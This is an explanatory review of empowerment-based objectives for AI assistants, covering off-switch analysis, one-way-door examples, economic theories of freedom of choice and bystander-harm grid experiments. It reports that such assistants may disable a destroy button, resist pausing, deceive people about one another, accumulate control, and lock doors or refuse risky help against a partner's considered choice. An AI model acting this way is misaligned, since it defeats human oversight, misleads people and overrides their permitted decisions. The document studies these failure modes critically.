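*A Fair Objective* contains a more general theorem, which assumes that the assistant fully maximises L and can bind itself to any plan. It also assumes one perfectly rational partner whose goals don't depend on whether the assistant makes commitments. Under these assumptions, if the assistant binds itself to the plan it would have followed anyway, the result is at least as good as any alternative, and usually better. The assistant behaves the same, but the partner can plan around what it will do. The proof doesn't cover several people, or partners who would misunderstand a complicated promise.

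### Pausing and destroying the assistant

Heitzig and Potham also study whether the assistant would let its partner switch it off. Pausing is reversible, but destroying the assistant permanently removes its help. Being able to do either is a form of power, so a working off switch has some value even if the partner rarely uses it.

Suppose the partner can effectively attain 100 goals while the assistant is running and 90 while it is paused, and each working button adds one goal. With γ_r = 0.99, the assistant leaves the pause button working if the partner would keep it paused less than about 9% of the time. If the partner can effectively attain only 40 goals during a pause, the limit drops to 0.7%.

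The assistant is less willing to leave the destroy button on. In a 2025 example with the same 100 goals, it always disables the button if the partner has a 1% chance of pressing it at each step. If the chance is 0.1%, it leaves the button on only when the partner could still attain about 92 goals without it.

The 2026 proof of this result contains an error that makes the assistant look more willing to be paused than it is. The paper now measures power in bits, with each button adding one bit, but the proof still uses the formula for numbers of goals. Correcting this, with ξη = 1, gives the condition

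p < 1 / (γ_r (2^d − 1)),

where p is the fraction of time the partner would keep the assistant paused and d is the number of bits they lose meanwhile. If a pause costs 3 bits, the assistant accepts being paused up to 14% of the time. If it costs 10 bits, the limit is 0.1%.

Either way, the assistant resists being paused when it estimates that it is very useful. People may most need the pause button when that estimate is wrong, but the condition doesn't account for this error.

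### What the authors expect but have not proved

*A Fair Objective* also lists behaviour that Heitzig and Potham expect but have not formally analysed. They think the assistant would usually follow social norms, because breaking a norm could harm people who expect others to follow it. They also expect the assistant to share resources fairly in most cases and to withhold dangerous items from people likely to hurt themselves.

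Some other behaviour on the list is less welcome. For example, the assistant might deceive people about one another. The 2025 version illustrates this with two people who each have a goal and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector always succeeds and the other person succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

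Each of two people does better to cooperate if they expect the other to defect, so the assistant can get both to cooperate by making each falsely believe that the other will defect. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, their combined power P is then −1.8 bits, compared with −3.3 bits if they hold accurate beliefs and one defects. The measure has no term for honesty. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant predicts, but they aren't sure that such deception is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases people's combined power.

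The assistant might also gain power without aiming to. In another 2025 example, it opens a series of boxes containing switches that each control some part of the world. The partner can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box. The assistant hands over the switches with labels the partner can read and keeps the rest, because passing on switches the partner can't use would delay the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the partner. If the next box opens only after someone flips the leftover switches, the assistant flips them, without knowing whether the partner would want the results. Because the measure includes only people's power, the assistant's score doesn't fall as its own control grows.

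These examples prove that such behaviour is possible, but not that it would be common. They also make it hard to believe that this objective will produce safe conduct without further rules.

### Who chooses the goals

The measure avoids guessing the partner's goal, but someone still has to list the possible goals. Suppose the list has one goal for each of 16 kitchen floor tiles and a single goal for the bathroom. If the assistant can unlock only one of the two rooms, the kitchen scores 4 bits and the bathroom scores 0. Even if no one considers the kitchen more important, it scores higher because the list divides it more finely.

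Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what large language models have learned about people's goals, which would require no data about the particular partner. They also consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to choose which goals to include. In the motorised chair, each combination of location and light pattern would then be a goal, and the light switches would again be worth 10 bits.

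Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues warn that an assistant maximising this measure can game the choice of goals if it can influence the list. For instance, it could divide easy goals into many small ones, which would raise the score without helping anyone. The researchers leave a detailed study and a possible repair to a separate manuscript, and they don't claim that the measure is a safe objective on its own.

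The behaviour model is open to similar distortion. In the 2025 version, the modelled partner expects the worst action the assistant hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because it is realistic. But the same model predicts how often the partner will succeed, so an assumption that improves the assistant's incentives can make its estimates of power less accurate.

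One compromise is to let the assistant gradually learn which goals are more likely and weight them accordingly, which would bring it closer to an assistance game. Another is to have the assistant pursue its partner's inferred goals, but only through actions that don't reduce people's long-term power. Both would make the help more targeted, but would require the assistant to model goals to some extent.

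The only experiment so far is a small one in the 2025 paper. A simulated partner stood behind a locked door, and every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have had the same reason to open the door, because each square beyond it was both a new outcome and a new goal. Heitzig and Potham have announced a companion paper with larger tests and asked others to look for flaws, but neither the paper nor any independent attempt to find flaws appears to have been published yet.

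## When keeping options open works against the partner

Empowerment and goal-attainment power both score a situation by how much it leaves open. But people often get what they want by closing off other possibilities. A couple who have a child can no longer go on holiday wherever they like, so an assistant that maximises empowerment could get in the way of people having children. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues use this example to illustrate what they consider perhaps the main risk of the approach.

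### A one-way door

Suppose a person is in a hub with four exits and goes out through one of them at each time step. Three exits lead to side rooms, and the person always returns from these before the next step. The fourth is a one-way door to a room with no further choices. The person wants to go there and stay.

The assistant can leave the one-way door open or lock it. If the door is open, the person has 2 bits of empowerment now and none after leaving. If it is locked, they have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits at every step.

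| One-way door | Bits now | Bits at each later step | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, and the person leaves | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Locked | 1.585 | 1.585 | 15.8 |

An assistant that considers only the current step leaves the door open, but one that maximises the discounted sum of bits over time, as in Myers and colleagues' effective empowerment, locks it. Locking gives the higher total for any discount factor γ above about 0.21, so even an assistant that gives little weight to the future can choose it.

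A goal-agnostic assistant doesn't know that the person wants to leave, but this doesn't change the result much. If it expects the person to use an open door with probability p at each step, the open door is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)) bits. With p = 1/4, that is 6.2 bits, still far below the 15.8 bits for locking it. Leaving the door open scores higher only if p is below about 3%, so the assistant locks the door unless it expects the person hardly ever to use it. The lander assistant that hovered instead of touching down had a similar incentive.

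Rewarding only the influence that people actually exert is one possible remedy, but it makes matters worse here. A person who is certain to take the one-way door is predictable, so their effective empowerment is zero while the door is open. If the assistant locks it and the person then wanders among the side rooms at random, their effective empowerment rises to 1.585 bits. Even an assistant that considers only the current step now has a reason to lock the door. The remedy works, however, for options the person would never have used. A family that always spends its holidays at the same lake loses no effective empowerment when a baby rules out trekking in Nepal.

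A longer horizon helps more, as long as it is part of the measure. The assistant can treat the next ten steps as a single plan, rather than scoring each step separately, and count the paths the person could follow from the hub. With the door locked, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, or 15.85 bits. With it open, all of those remain and another 29,524 end in the one-way room, for a total of 16.43 bits. Leaving the door open scores higher at any horizon, because locking it can only remove paths.

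The step-by-step total gives the opposite answer because it scores the person again after they have left, when they have no choices, even though they chose to leave. But this repeated scoring also gives an assistant a reason to prevent irreversible accidents. An assistant that counts paths from the start scores a path that ends with a broken tool the same as any other.

### Which options are worth having

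Economists have studied the value of options for decades, usually by asking how to rank menus, or sets of options from which a person can pick one. Amartya Sen (1987) observes in *Freedom of Choice* that in standard theory, a menu's value depends only on the option the person picks. If every other option disappeared, the person would be considered just as well off. Sen questions whether this is reasonable, since having a choice may also matter in itself.

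Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus purely by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- **No choice:** all menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- **Expansion:** adding a second option to a single-option menu increases freedom.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other.

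Together, these harmless-looking axioms allow only one consistent ranking, in which the menu with more options always offers more freedom. For example, they imply that a menu of bus and train offers as much freedom as a menu of taxi and tram. A bus alone offers as much freedom as a taxi alone by the no-choice axiom, and adding a train to both keeps them equal by independence, so bus and train equals taxi and train. A train alone also equals a tram alone, and adding a taxi to both shows that taxi and train equals taxi and tram. The expansion axiom then puts bus and train above bus alone, and adding a taxi to both puts three options above two. The same steps work for menus of any size.

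Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting options a "naive principle". In a world without chance, empowerment also counts distinguishable outcomes, so a red bus and a blue bus on the same route count as two if the measure includes colour. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004) note in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that several similar options may give less freedom than the same number of distinct ones.

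Sen responded to Pattanaik and Xu in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), published in the same journal issue as their paper. Barberà and colleagues quote his example about going home from the office. In one situation he may hop home on one leg but not walk, and in the other he may walk but not hop. He would much rather walk, so he finds it absurd to say that he is equally free in both, as the no-choice axiom implies. A similar argument counts against the expansion axiom, since someone who can already walk home gains little from permission to hop.

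Empowerment is 0 bits in both of Sen's situations. If he could either hop or crawl, it would be 1 bit, so an assistant that maximised his empowerment would replace the walk with that choice. Empowerment is also 0 bits in a room with no further choices, whether the room is a prison cell or a home that someone has wanted for years.

One response is to count only options that someone might sensibly want. Barberà and colleagues credit this idea to Jones and Sugden, who call an option significant if some reasonable person in the same position would prefer it to every other available option. Adding an option then increases freedom if the option is significant and has no effect otherwise.

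These two rules are incompatible with the no-choice axiom. Adding walking to a menu with only hopping increases freedom, but adding hopping to a menu with only walking does not. If the two single-option menus offered equal freedom, the menu with both options would offer more freedom than itself.

Goal-attainment power avoids the contradiction because it does not satisfy the no-choice axiom. Suppose the listed goals are getting home and getting home without attracting stares. Someone who can only walk can attain both goals and has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only hop can attain one and has 0 bits. Someone who can do either still has 1 bit. The measure is therefore consistent with Sen's position on both axioms.

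Sugden also distinguished the value of having an option from the value of choosing. Someone with three evenly matched job offers has a lot to think about, but a fourth, clearly better offer leaves them nothing to decide. If they were equally likely to take any of the three, their effective empowerment, which is measured from the choices they actually make, falls from 1.585 bits to zero. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would have a reason not to mention the best job.

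### Giving some outcomes more weight

Weighting outcomes can also change what the assistant does at the one-way door. Suppose each side room satisfies one listed goal and the one-way room satisfies k others. If the assistant adds up goal-attainment power over time with γ = 0.9, locking the door is still worth 15.8 bits. Leaving it open is worth

log₂(3 + k) + 9 log₂ k,

which is 11.3 bits for k = 2 and 16.8 for k = 3. The assistant therefore leaves the door open once the room satisfies at least three goals. (This uses a simple discounted sum, not Heitzig and Potham's own formula for adding up power over time.)

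The assistant needs a source for its weights. Barberà and colleagues point out that, on Jones and Sugden's approach, the person's own preferences need not be among those a reasonable person might have. If the assistant takes its weights from what people typically want, it will give a hermit's cell very little weight and will close off that option even when its partner wants to be a hermit.

### Not knowing what one will want

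A person may value a larger menu simply because they don't yet know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and pick from it later. Someone booking a restaurant for tomorrow may prefer one that serves both fish and meat to one that serves only fish or only meat. The value of a menu A is then

V(A) = Σ p_i · max over x in A of u_i(x),

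where p_i is the probability that the person turns out to have taste i and u_i(x) is how much they would then like option x.

Suppose the person is equally likely to want fish or meat tomorrow, and a dish is worth 1 if it suits them and 0 if it doesn't. A menu with only trout and a menu with only steak each have an expected value of 0.5. Adding salmon leaves the trout menu at 0.5, because trout already suits them if they want fish, but raises the steak menu to 1. This breaks the independence axiom, under which two equally good menus would remain equally good after the same addition. Both two-dish menus provide 1 bit of empowerment, despite their different values to the person.

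Giving each dish a fixed weight and adding up the weights wouldn't solve this, since salmon would add the same amount to either menu. The value of a bit also depends on how uncertain the person is. If they were 90% sure of wanting fish, adding steak to the trout menu would raise the menu's value only from 0.9 to 1, but their empowerment would still rise by a full bit.

Counting options is reasonable in one case, when the assistant knows nothing about its partner's tastes. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, discusses the economist Kenneth Arrow's version of this formula and notes that it can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count when every possible ranking of the options is equally likely. But most designers know something about their users' tastes, such as that nearly everyone would rather walk home than hop.

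Kreps's model also helps explain the mistake at the one-way door. In its simplest version, people get satisfaction only from their final choice, so flexibility has value only before they choose. But the far-sighted assistant keeps scoring the person's menu after they have chosen.

Keeping the person in the hub would make sense if they might regret entering the one-way room. Suppose the room is worth 1 per step to someone who keeps liking it and 0 to someone who regrets going in, while staying in the hub is worth 0.6. Going in has the higher expected value as long as the chance of regret is below 40%. The number of exits from the hub doesn't affect this calculation.

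Kreps also assumes that a larger menu is never worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends his analysis to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, would rather have a menu of only salad than a menu of salad and burgers, because she expects the burgers to tempt her.

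Empowerment can't represent a partner's preference for fewer options, because it never falls when the partner gains an option and their existing options stay the same. If Alice locks her biscuits in a box with a timer, an assistant that maximises her empowerment has a reason to open the box. Goal-attainment power can fall when the partner has too many options, but only because the partner makes more mistakes in choosing among them.

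### Risks the partner chooses to take

A far-sighted assistant may also stop its partner from taking risks. Suppose a climber has 16 options each day, or 4 bits of empowerment, and asks the assistant for help with one climb tomorrow. The climb is a seventeenth option, so it adds log₂ 17 − 4 = 0.087 bits to tomorrow's empowerment. If the climber is sure to go and would die with probability d, and γ = 0.99 per day, the expected loss over the following days is

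d × 0.99 × 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 396d bits.

The assistant refuses to help if the risk of death is above about 1 in 4,500. With γ = 0.999, it refuses above about 1 in 46,000. These thresholds are the same no matter how much the climb means to the climber.

An assistant that considers only the current step has the opposite fault. It would provide the rope but also poison, because each adds an option. Changing γ can't solve both problems, since a risk the person has carefully considered and a careless mistake may reduce their future empowerment by the same number of bits.

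Because of a similar trade-off, Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to withhold dangerous items from people likely to hurt themselves. This makes sense when someone is in a crisis, but much less so when a healthy adult wants to take up a dangerous sport.

Empowerment also doesn't distinguish between losing an option by accident and having someone take it away. Going from four exits to three reduces empowerment by 0.415 bits whether a rockfall blocks the fourth or the assistant locks it. Sen argues that deliberately violating another person's freedom is especially objectionable. Barberà and colleagues make the related point that a man who can't become a footballer arguably loses more freedom if the state bars him because he is black than if a physical disability prevents him.

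Foster imagines a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher. She would have preferred civil engineering, but her society considers it unsuitable for women and has removed it from her choices. An assistant that locks a door to protect its partner's later options limits their choices in the same way, even though it does so for their benefit.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant would ask for confirmation, which guards against slips without overruling a considered decision, but the assistant would still have an incentive to stall.

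The assistant could also pursue some other objective and use power only as a constraint. Heitzig and Potham mention rules under which people's long-term power must not decrease over time or fall below its starting level, though they warn that such rules may be impossible to satisfy. Under these rules, the assistant would still have to stop the person at the one-way door, because going through reduces their later power.

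A narrower rule would only forbid the assistant from removing options its partner has now. The assistant could not lock the one-way door or block the climber's path, but it could help a couple who want a child. It would still need a separate reason to help, such as an instruction or an estimate of what its partner wants.

The narrower rule would also prevent the assistant from keeping its promise to Alice, because refusing her fast-food order removes an option she has at that moment. The designers could exempt options that a partner has asked to give up, but the assistant would then have to decide whether Alice's earlier request still counts after she asks it to forget that request.

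## Effects on people the assistant does not serve

A robot that helps a nurse shares the ward with patients, visitors and other staff. These people are bystanders, because the robot isn't there to serve them. They can decide whether anyone uses it. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic man who researches assistive robots, as saying that patients won't use a device regularly unless it makes their caregiver's life much easier.

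### How one person's gain becomes another's loss

Suppose a heavy box blocks the door of the partner's room, while the bystander's door across the corridor is clear. Someone with a clear door can go out or stay in, which is 1 bit of empowerment, while someone behind a blocked door has 0 bits. The assistant can push the box into an alcove or in front of the bystander's door. Either move gives the partner 1 bit, so an assistant that maximises only the partner's empowerment has no preference between them. It will block the bystander's door if that door is slightly closer than the alcove.

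The two people's interests don't conflict here, because the alcove would suit both. Yang and colleagues found the same thing in a simulated grid where the partner and bystander could both succeed and could even stand on the same goal square. They trained four assistants, each on a different measure: empowerment, the variance substitute and two measures of reachable states. All four blocked a hallway that the bystander needed.

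People can also reduce each other's influence by moving around. Shah and colleagues model this as an interference channel, in which each agent's actions are a signal to its own future state and noise in everyone else's. Suppose the partner can step left, step right or wait, giving an empowerment of 1.585 bits. If a bystander moves unpredictably and blocks the right-hand square half the time, stepping right often has the same result as waiting, and the partner's empowerment falls to 1.17 bits. An assistant could restore it to 1.585 bits by holding the bystander still somewhere else, but this would leave the bystander with no empowerment.

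In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, 99 members of a flock of 100 maximised the remaining member's control over its own direction. That member's empowerment rose, and it moved against the rest of the flock. The others lined up with one another and lost their own freedom of direction. In this case the helpers lost freedom, but an assistant may reduce the freedom of someone who never agreed to help.

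### Defining the harm

Yang and colleagues first posted their study in November 2025 and revised it in 2026. They define a bystander's disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's empowerment, added up over time with discounting and averaged over starting situations. If D is positive, the bystander would have had more influence with the reference assistant.

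Whether an assistant's behaviour counts as harm can depend on the reference it is compared with. Suppose a bystander is shut in a corner and the trained assistant ignores them. They are no worse off than if there were no assistant, but they are worse off than with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have let them out. Yang and colleagues use a random assistant as the reference.

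Their theorem concerns actions that help the partner by at least some set amount and harm the bystander by at least another. Under the theorem, the bystander's loss depends on how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant would in the same situations. Suppose blocking a certain doorway is such an action. If the trained assistant blocks it with probability 0.8 and the reference assistant with probability 0.2, each visit to that situation adds 0.6 to the total difference, with later visits discounted.

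This is nearly true by definition, since an assistant that takes more harmful actions will do more harm unless its other actions make up for it. But it does mean that a floor plan alone isn't enough to judge whether bystanders are at risk, because two assistants in the same building can treat them very differently.

### Four hundred small rooms

To test this, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a collection of simulated grid worlds. For the revised study they generated 400 random 5 × 5 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant capability. The partner and the bystander each planned a path to their own goal. In every layout, one assistant learned to maximise the partner's empowerment three steps ahead, and another learned to infer the partner's goal and help with it. Neither received a reward for the bystander's empowerment.

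The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off than with the random assistant. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| What the assistant can do | Harm under empowerment | Harm under goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

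The original table's caption describes these as layouts where the assistant disempowers the "user", the study's word for the partner. This is a slip, since the rest of the paper makes clear that the rates concern the bystander.

The difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance for the two assistants with bodies (p = 0.39 and p = 0.47), but it is far too large to be chance for the two without. Goal inference was therefore no safer for bystanders than empowerment maximisation in these grids, and much more dangerous when the assistant was powerful. An assistant that has settled on one destination for its partner gains nothing by keeping the rest of the grid accessible.

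It isn't entirely clear how much this assistant inferred. An appendix states that an assistant which maximises the partner's chance of reaching a goal can also observe that goal, so the comparison may be with an assistant that already knows what its partner wants.

### Why freezing made such a difference

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the partner's progress, and that it can remove this noise by freezing the bystander. The empowerment assistant calculates its partner's influence by simulating futures in which the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for those movements and has less reason to stop them.

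If this hypothesis is right, the low rate under empowerment is due in large part to a simplification. An assistant that correctly simulated the effect of freezing would predict that a motionless bystander can make the partner's moves more reliable, as in the earlier example, where the partner's empowerment rose from 1.17 to 1.585 bits. It would then have the same reason as the goal-inference assistant to freeze people.

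The reference also changes from row to row. In the last row, the random assistant can freeze the bystander too, and sometimes will, so an assistant that never freezes the bystander has an advantage over the random one even without moving any boxes.

As the assistant becomes more capable, the rate of harm to the bystander under empowerment rises from 43% to 56%, then falls to 31% and 27%. The rise is within the range of chance, but the fall from 56% to 31% is not. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help its partner, so it is less likely to choose one that happens to hurt the bystander. An assistant without a body probably also does less harm because it can't stand in anyone's way. Under goal inference, the same extra freedom made almost no difference (61% against 58%).

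### How bystanders lost influence

Yang and colleagues also watched the assistants in some of the layouts with the most harm, and found that the harm came about in a different way at each level of capability.

- **Occupying the goal:** An assistant that could only push moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. This happened under empowerment but not under goal inference.
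- **Making a bottleneck:** An assistant that could push and pull gathered boxes from the sides of an open area into a narrow passage and stood in it until the partner came that way. It did not do this in every training run.
- **Leaving someone trapped:** In one layout the bystander began in a corner behind a box. An assistant that could have moved any box left it there, because the partner's goal never appeared in that corner. The harm was worse under goal inference, since an assistant that maximises empowerment at least counts the corner as somewhere the partner could go.
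- **Freezing:** An assistant with that ability repeatedly froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the partner.

Only freezing acts on the bystander directly. The trapped bystander was worse off only compared with having a random assistant, which might have moved the box by luck. Many people would still blame an assistant that could have freed someone without giving anything up and didn't, but failing to free someone is different from blocking their way.

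### What a five-by-five grid can show

The grids show that an assistant with no hostile purpose can take influence away from bystanders in many layouts. They can't show how often this would happen in a home or a hospital, because a 5 × 5 grid has only 25 squares for walls, boxes and people, so almost everyone obstructs someone else.

The layouts are also a biased sample. The program that generates them puts the partner in a spot with few exits and surrounds the partner with boxes. It is supposed to keep the remaining boxes out of the bystander's path, though the trapped bystander shows that this didn't always leave the bystander free. The partner therefore usually has a lot of empowerment to gain at the start, while the bystander has a lot to lose.

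Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment is also rough. It tries each of a person's possible first moves, has everyone move at random for the rest of the three steps, and measures how much the first move reveals about where the person ends up. This undervalues any option that takes a planned sequence of moves, such as walking round a box. The similar estimate in the 2025 version can exceed effective empowerment, although the paper calls it a lower bound. For example, effective empowerment is zero for a hiker who always takes the north trail, but an estimate that assumes random choices gives 2 bits.

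The simulated bystanders do not complain, wait for the assistant to leave, or learn to avoid it. Yang and colleagues list adaptive bystanders as a subject for future work. People might find ways round a clumsy assistant or stop using a hallway, and the present tests would not reveal either response.

### Counting the bystander too

The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the partner's and the bystander's empowerment. In the corridor example, putting the box in the alcove gives a total of 2 bits and blocking either door gives 1, so the assistant would now choose the alcove.

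Yang and colleagues tested this in 110 layouts with different positions for the goal and the key needed to enter it. An assistant that maximised only the partner's empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of them. According to the revised paper, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change it significantly in the rest. The bystander collected more reward and the partner less, and both differences were statistically significant.

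The two versions of the paper differ on these groups. According to an appendix to the 2025 version, the bystander's empowerment rose in 51 of the 106 layouts (48%) and did not rise in the other 55. The figures are presumably swapped in one version. Where empowerment rose, it was only about 2% higher than with a random assistant. Elsewhere it was 0.6% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

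The partner can stay trapped if the corridor has no alcove. The box must then block one of the two doors, and the total is 1 bit either way, so the assistant no longer has any reason to free the partner. In an example grid from the study, the partner still did better with the joint objective than with a random assistant, but clearly worse than with an assistant of their own.

Adding up bits across people also keeps the problems of empowerment itself. If a bystander stands beside the ten light switches from the earlier example, powering the switches adds 10 bits to the total, while opening the partner's door adds 1. With ten bystanders and equal weights, the partner gets only one eleventh of the total weight. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no established way to choose the weights. The assistant would also have to know what each bystander can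 do, which is hard to find out for strangers.

Another option is to have the assistant keep serving the partner but forbid it from leaving a bystander with less empowerment than they would have had without the assistant. This rule forbids blocking the bystander's door but allows using the alcove. If there is no alcove, the assistant cannot help at all, which may be too strict when the partner is trapped and the bystander would be only slightly inconvenienced.

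### Robots among pedestrians

When a robot crosses a crowded space to reach its own destination, everyone around it is a bystander. In one recorded run of the navigation test by van der Heiden and colleagues, a robot trained with a leading navigation method arrived after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five people had reached their destinations. The robot rewarded for people's empowerment stopped to let them pass and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five had arrived. It also made fewer sudden changes in acceleration.

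This consideration delayed the robot very little on average across all runs, because people and the robot needed the same space only briefly. In Disempower-Grid, a box in a hallway can stay there until the episode ends, so waiting doesn't resolve the conflict.

*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses pedestrians' empowerment to evaluate robots, not to train them. The study ran 500 simulated trials with each of four navigation methods. In each trial, people and a robot started around a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The pedestrians' empowerment fell as they converged on the centre and recovered once they had passed, and it was lower in larger crowds. A standard measure of discomfort stayed at zero for most of a trial and jumped only during close encounters, so empowerment showed earlier that people were running out of room.

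However, much of this decline comes from the other pedestrians. Baddam and colleagues had no condition in which people crossed without a robot, so their results don't isolate the robot's share. A collision also ends the trial, and the average score covers only the time before it, so a robot that often hits people can still score well. With one of the methods, the robot reached its destination in only 5% of trials. Baddam and colleagues present the score and the arrival rate as separate information, and a designer who relied on empowerment alone could pick a dangerous robot.

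The researchers tested no human participants and say that user studies must establish whether the measure matches how empowered people feel. Someone who walks into the middle of a crowded room to join their friends, for example, loses empowerment by this measure with every step, but may not feel less empowered.

### Whose empowerment should count

If an assistant should consider bystanders, someone has to decide which ones, and how much weight to give them. Giving everyone as much empowerment as possible isn't always right, even when nobody's interests conflict. A locked medicine cabinet lowers the empowerment of every patient on a ward, so a robot that gave weight to patients' empowerment would have a reason to leave it unlocked. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power, and they expect difficulties over who counts as human when the approach covers very large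 populations.

Some losses also affect people as a group. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, use "empowerment" in a political sense, to mean users' ability to influence the systems that act for them. They found that spam filters gave individual users much better inboxes, but that there was a collapse in people's organised capacity to challenge how filtering worked. A measure of where each person could go in the next three steps would not detect this kind of loss.

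Designers can also deliberately turn an assistant against people by giving those people's empowerment a negative weight, as in the dungeon game. But even without such a weight, an assistant may give a partner the means to harm others. Suppose the partner can be in any of three places, which gives them 1.585 bits of empowerment, and a bystander can go out or stay in, which gives them 1 bit. If the assistant gave the partner a lock for the bystander's door, the partner could also choose whether the door is locked. This would double the partner's possible outcomes and add 1 bit to their empowerment, but locking the door would reduce the bystander's empowerment to zero.

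An assistant that maximises the partner's empowerment hands over the lock even if it is certain that the partner will lock the door. An assistant that maximises joint empowerment hands it over unless it is certain that the partner will lock the door, because handing it over adds 1 − p bits to the total, where p is the probability of that happening. An assistant that maximises Heitzig and Potham's measure, with all three aversion parameters set to 1, hands it over only if p is below one third.

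Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because it is averse to inequality. They haven't analysed this formally, and they leave people's power over one another to later research. The threshold of one third is an improvement, but the assistant would still accept a one-in-four chance of someone being locked in. It also has to judge what its partner intends to do in order to estimate p.

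## What the assistant must still know about the person

An assistant has to predict what its partner will do with a lock before handing it over, even if the assistant's objective never mentions a goal. The term "goal-agnostic" makes this easy to miss, because an assistant could know three separate things about a person. It could know their present goal, such as getting to the kitchen. It could know which goals people might have, such as reaching a room but not producing a certain pattern of lights. It could also know how people act, for example that someone who wants to get to the kitchen usually presses the button marked "kitchen" but makes a mistake one time in ten.

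All empowerment-based methods are designed to work without a belief about the person's current goal, but each still relies on assumptions about possible goals, how people act, or both.

### What each method takes for granted

The table lists what designers have to supply, or let the assistant learn, apart from the physical effects of actions.

| Method | Partner's actions | What counts as an outcome | Horizon | Partner's behaviour | Prior over goals |
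|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | Observed | Whatever the candidate goals mention | Discount factor | How people with each goal would act | Yes, updated by observation |
| Empowerment | Which ones are possible | Designer's choice | Designer's choice | Not needed | None stated |
| AvE | Which ones are possible | Where partner and objects end up | Length of simulated runs | Treated as random | None in the bonus |
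| Entropic choice | Not needed | Partner's later state | Designer's choice | Learned from where the partner goes | None stated |
| ESR | Observed | The whole shared state | Random, average set by γ | Learned from this partner | None in training, uniform in the theorem |
| Empower | Text that programmers wrote | Later text | Set by a surprisal threshold | A language model's predictions | Implicit in those predictions |
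| Goal-attainment power | Which ones are possible | States named in the list of goals | Discount factor | How people with each goal would act | A list with equal weights |

Empowerment maximisation requires the least knowledge of the person being assisted. The assistant doesn't have to watch them at all, although the dungeon assistant did need a rule about which of its partner's actions to expect.

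However, a designer who chooses which outcomes to measure is also assuming which goals the person might have. In a world without chance, empowerment over a set of outcomes equals goal-attainment power over a list with one goal for each outcome. So a designer who leaves the light switches out of the measured outcomes has assumed that nobody wants to choose a pattern of lights, and one who counts every square of a floor has made each square a possible goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* makes this choice explicitly and requires only that every state belong to at least one goal, which Heitzig and Potham call "a very weak form of goal-agnosticism".

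It is debatable whether a list with equal weights amounts to a belief about the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that goal-attainment power carries no prior, because the assistant knows the list but holds no view about which goal is the real one. They also show that the score is what someone would calculate who considered all N goals equally likely:

W = log₂ N + log₂ (average chance of success),

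where C^ζ plays the part of the chance of success for each goal. With four goals, two of them certain and two impossible, this gives 2 + log₂ ½ = 1 bit. Both descriptions are correct. The assistant has no opinion about its partner, but it acts exactly like an assistant that thinks the four goals equally likely.

The weights also affect the assistant's forecasts. A person's chance of reaching a goal depends on what everyone else does, and Heitzig and Potham have the assistant average other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Suppose a bystander stands in a hallway with nine listed goals to the left and one, the canteen, to the right. An even average predicts that they will go left nine times in ten. At lunchtime most people go right, so the forecast is badly wrong, and the assistant may send the person it is helping into the crowd.

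### What behaviour cannot reveal

The best argument for avoiding beliefs about present goals comes from a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees the actions but not the reward function or the planner that produced them.

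Suppose someone takes the stairs every day when they could take the lift. They may like stairs and choose what they like, hate stairs and reliably choose what they hate, or have no preference and climb out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching the person for another year won't show which is true. In general, reversing both what a person wants and whether they choose what they want leaves every prediction about their behaviour unchanged.

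Armstrong and Mindermann prove that picking the simplest account of a person's behaviour doesn't recover their preferences, because absurd accounts are almost as simple as any account can be. "Hates everything they choose" takes only a few more symbols to write down than "likes everything they choose", and a realistic description of human tastes, habits and mistakes is much longer than either. To recover preferences, an observer therefore has to make assumptions about how rational people are, and in which ways, that can't be drawn from the behaviour itself.

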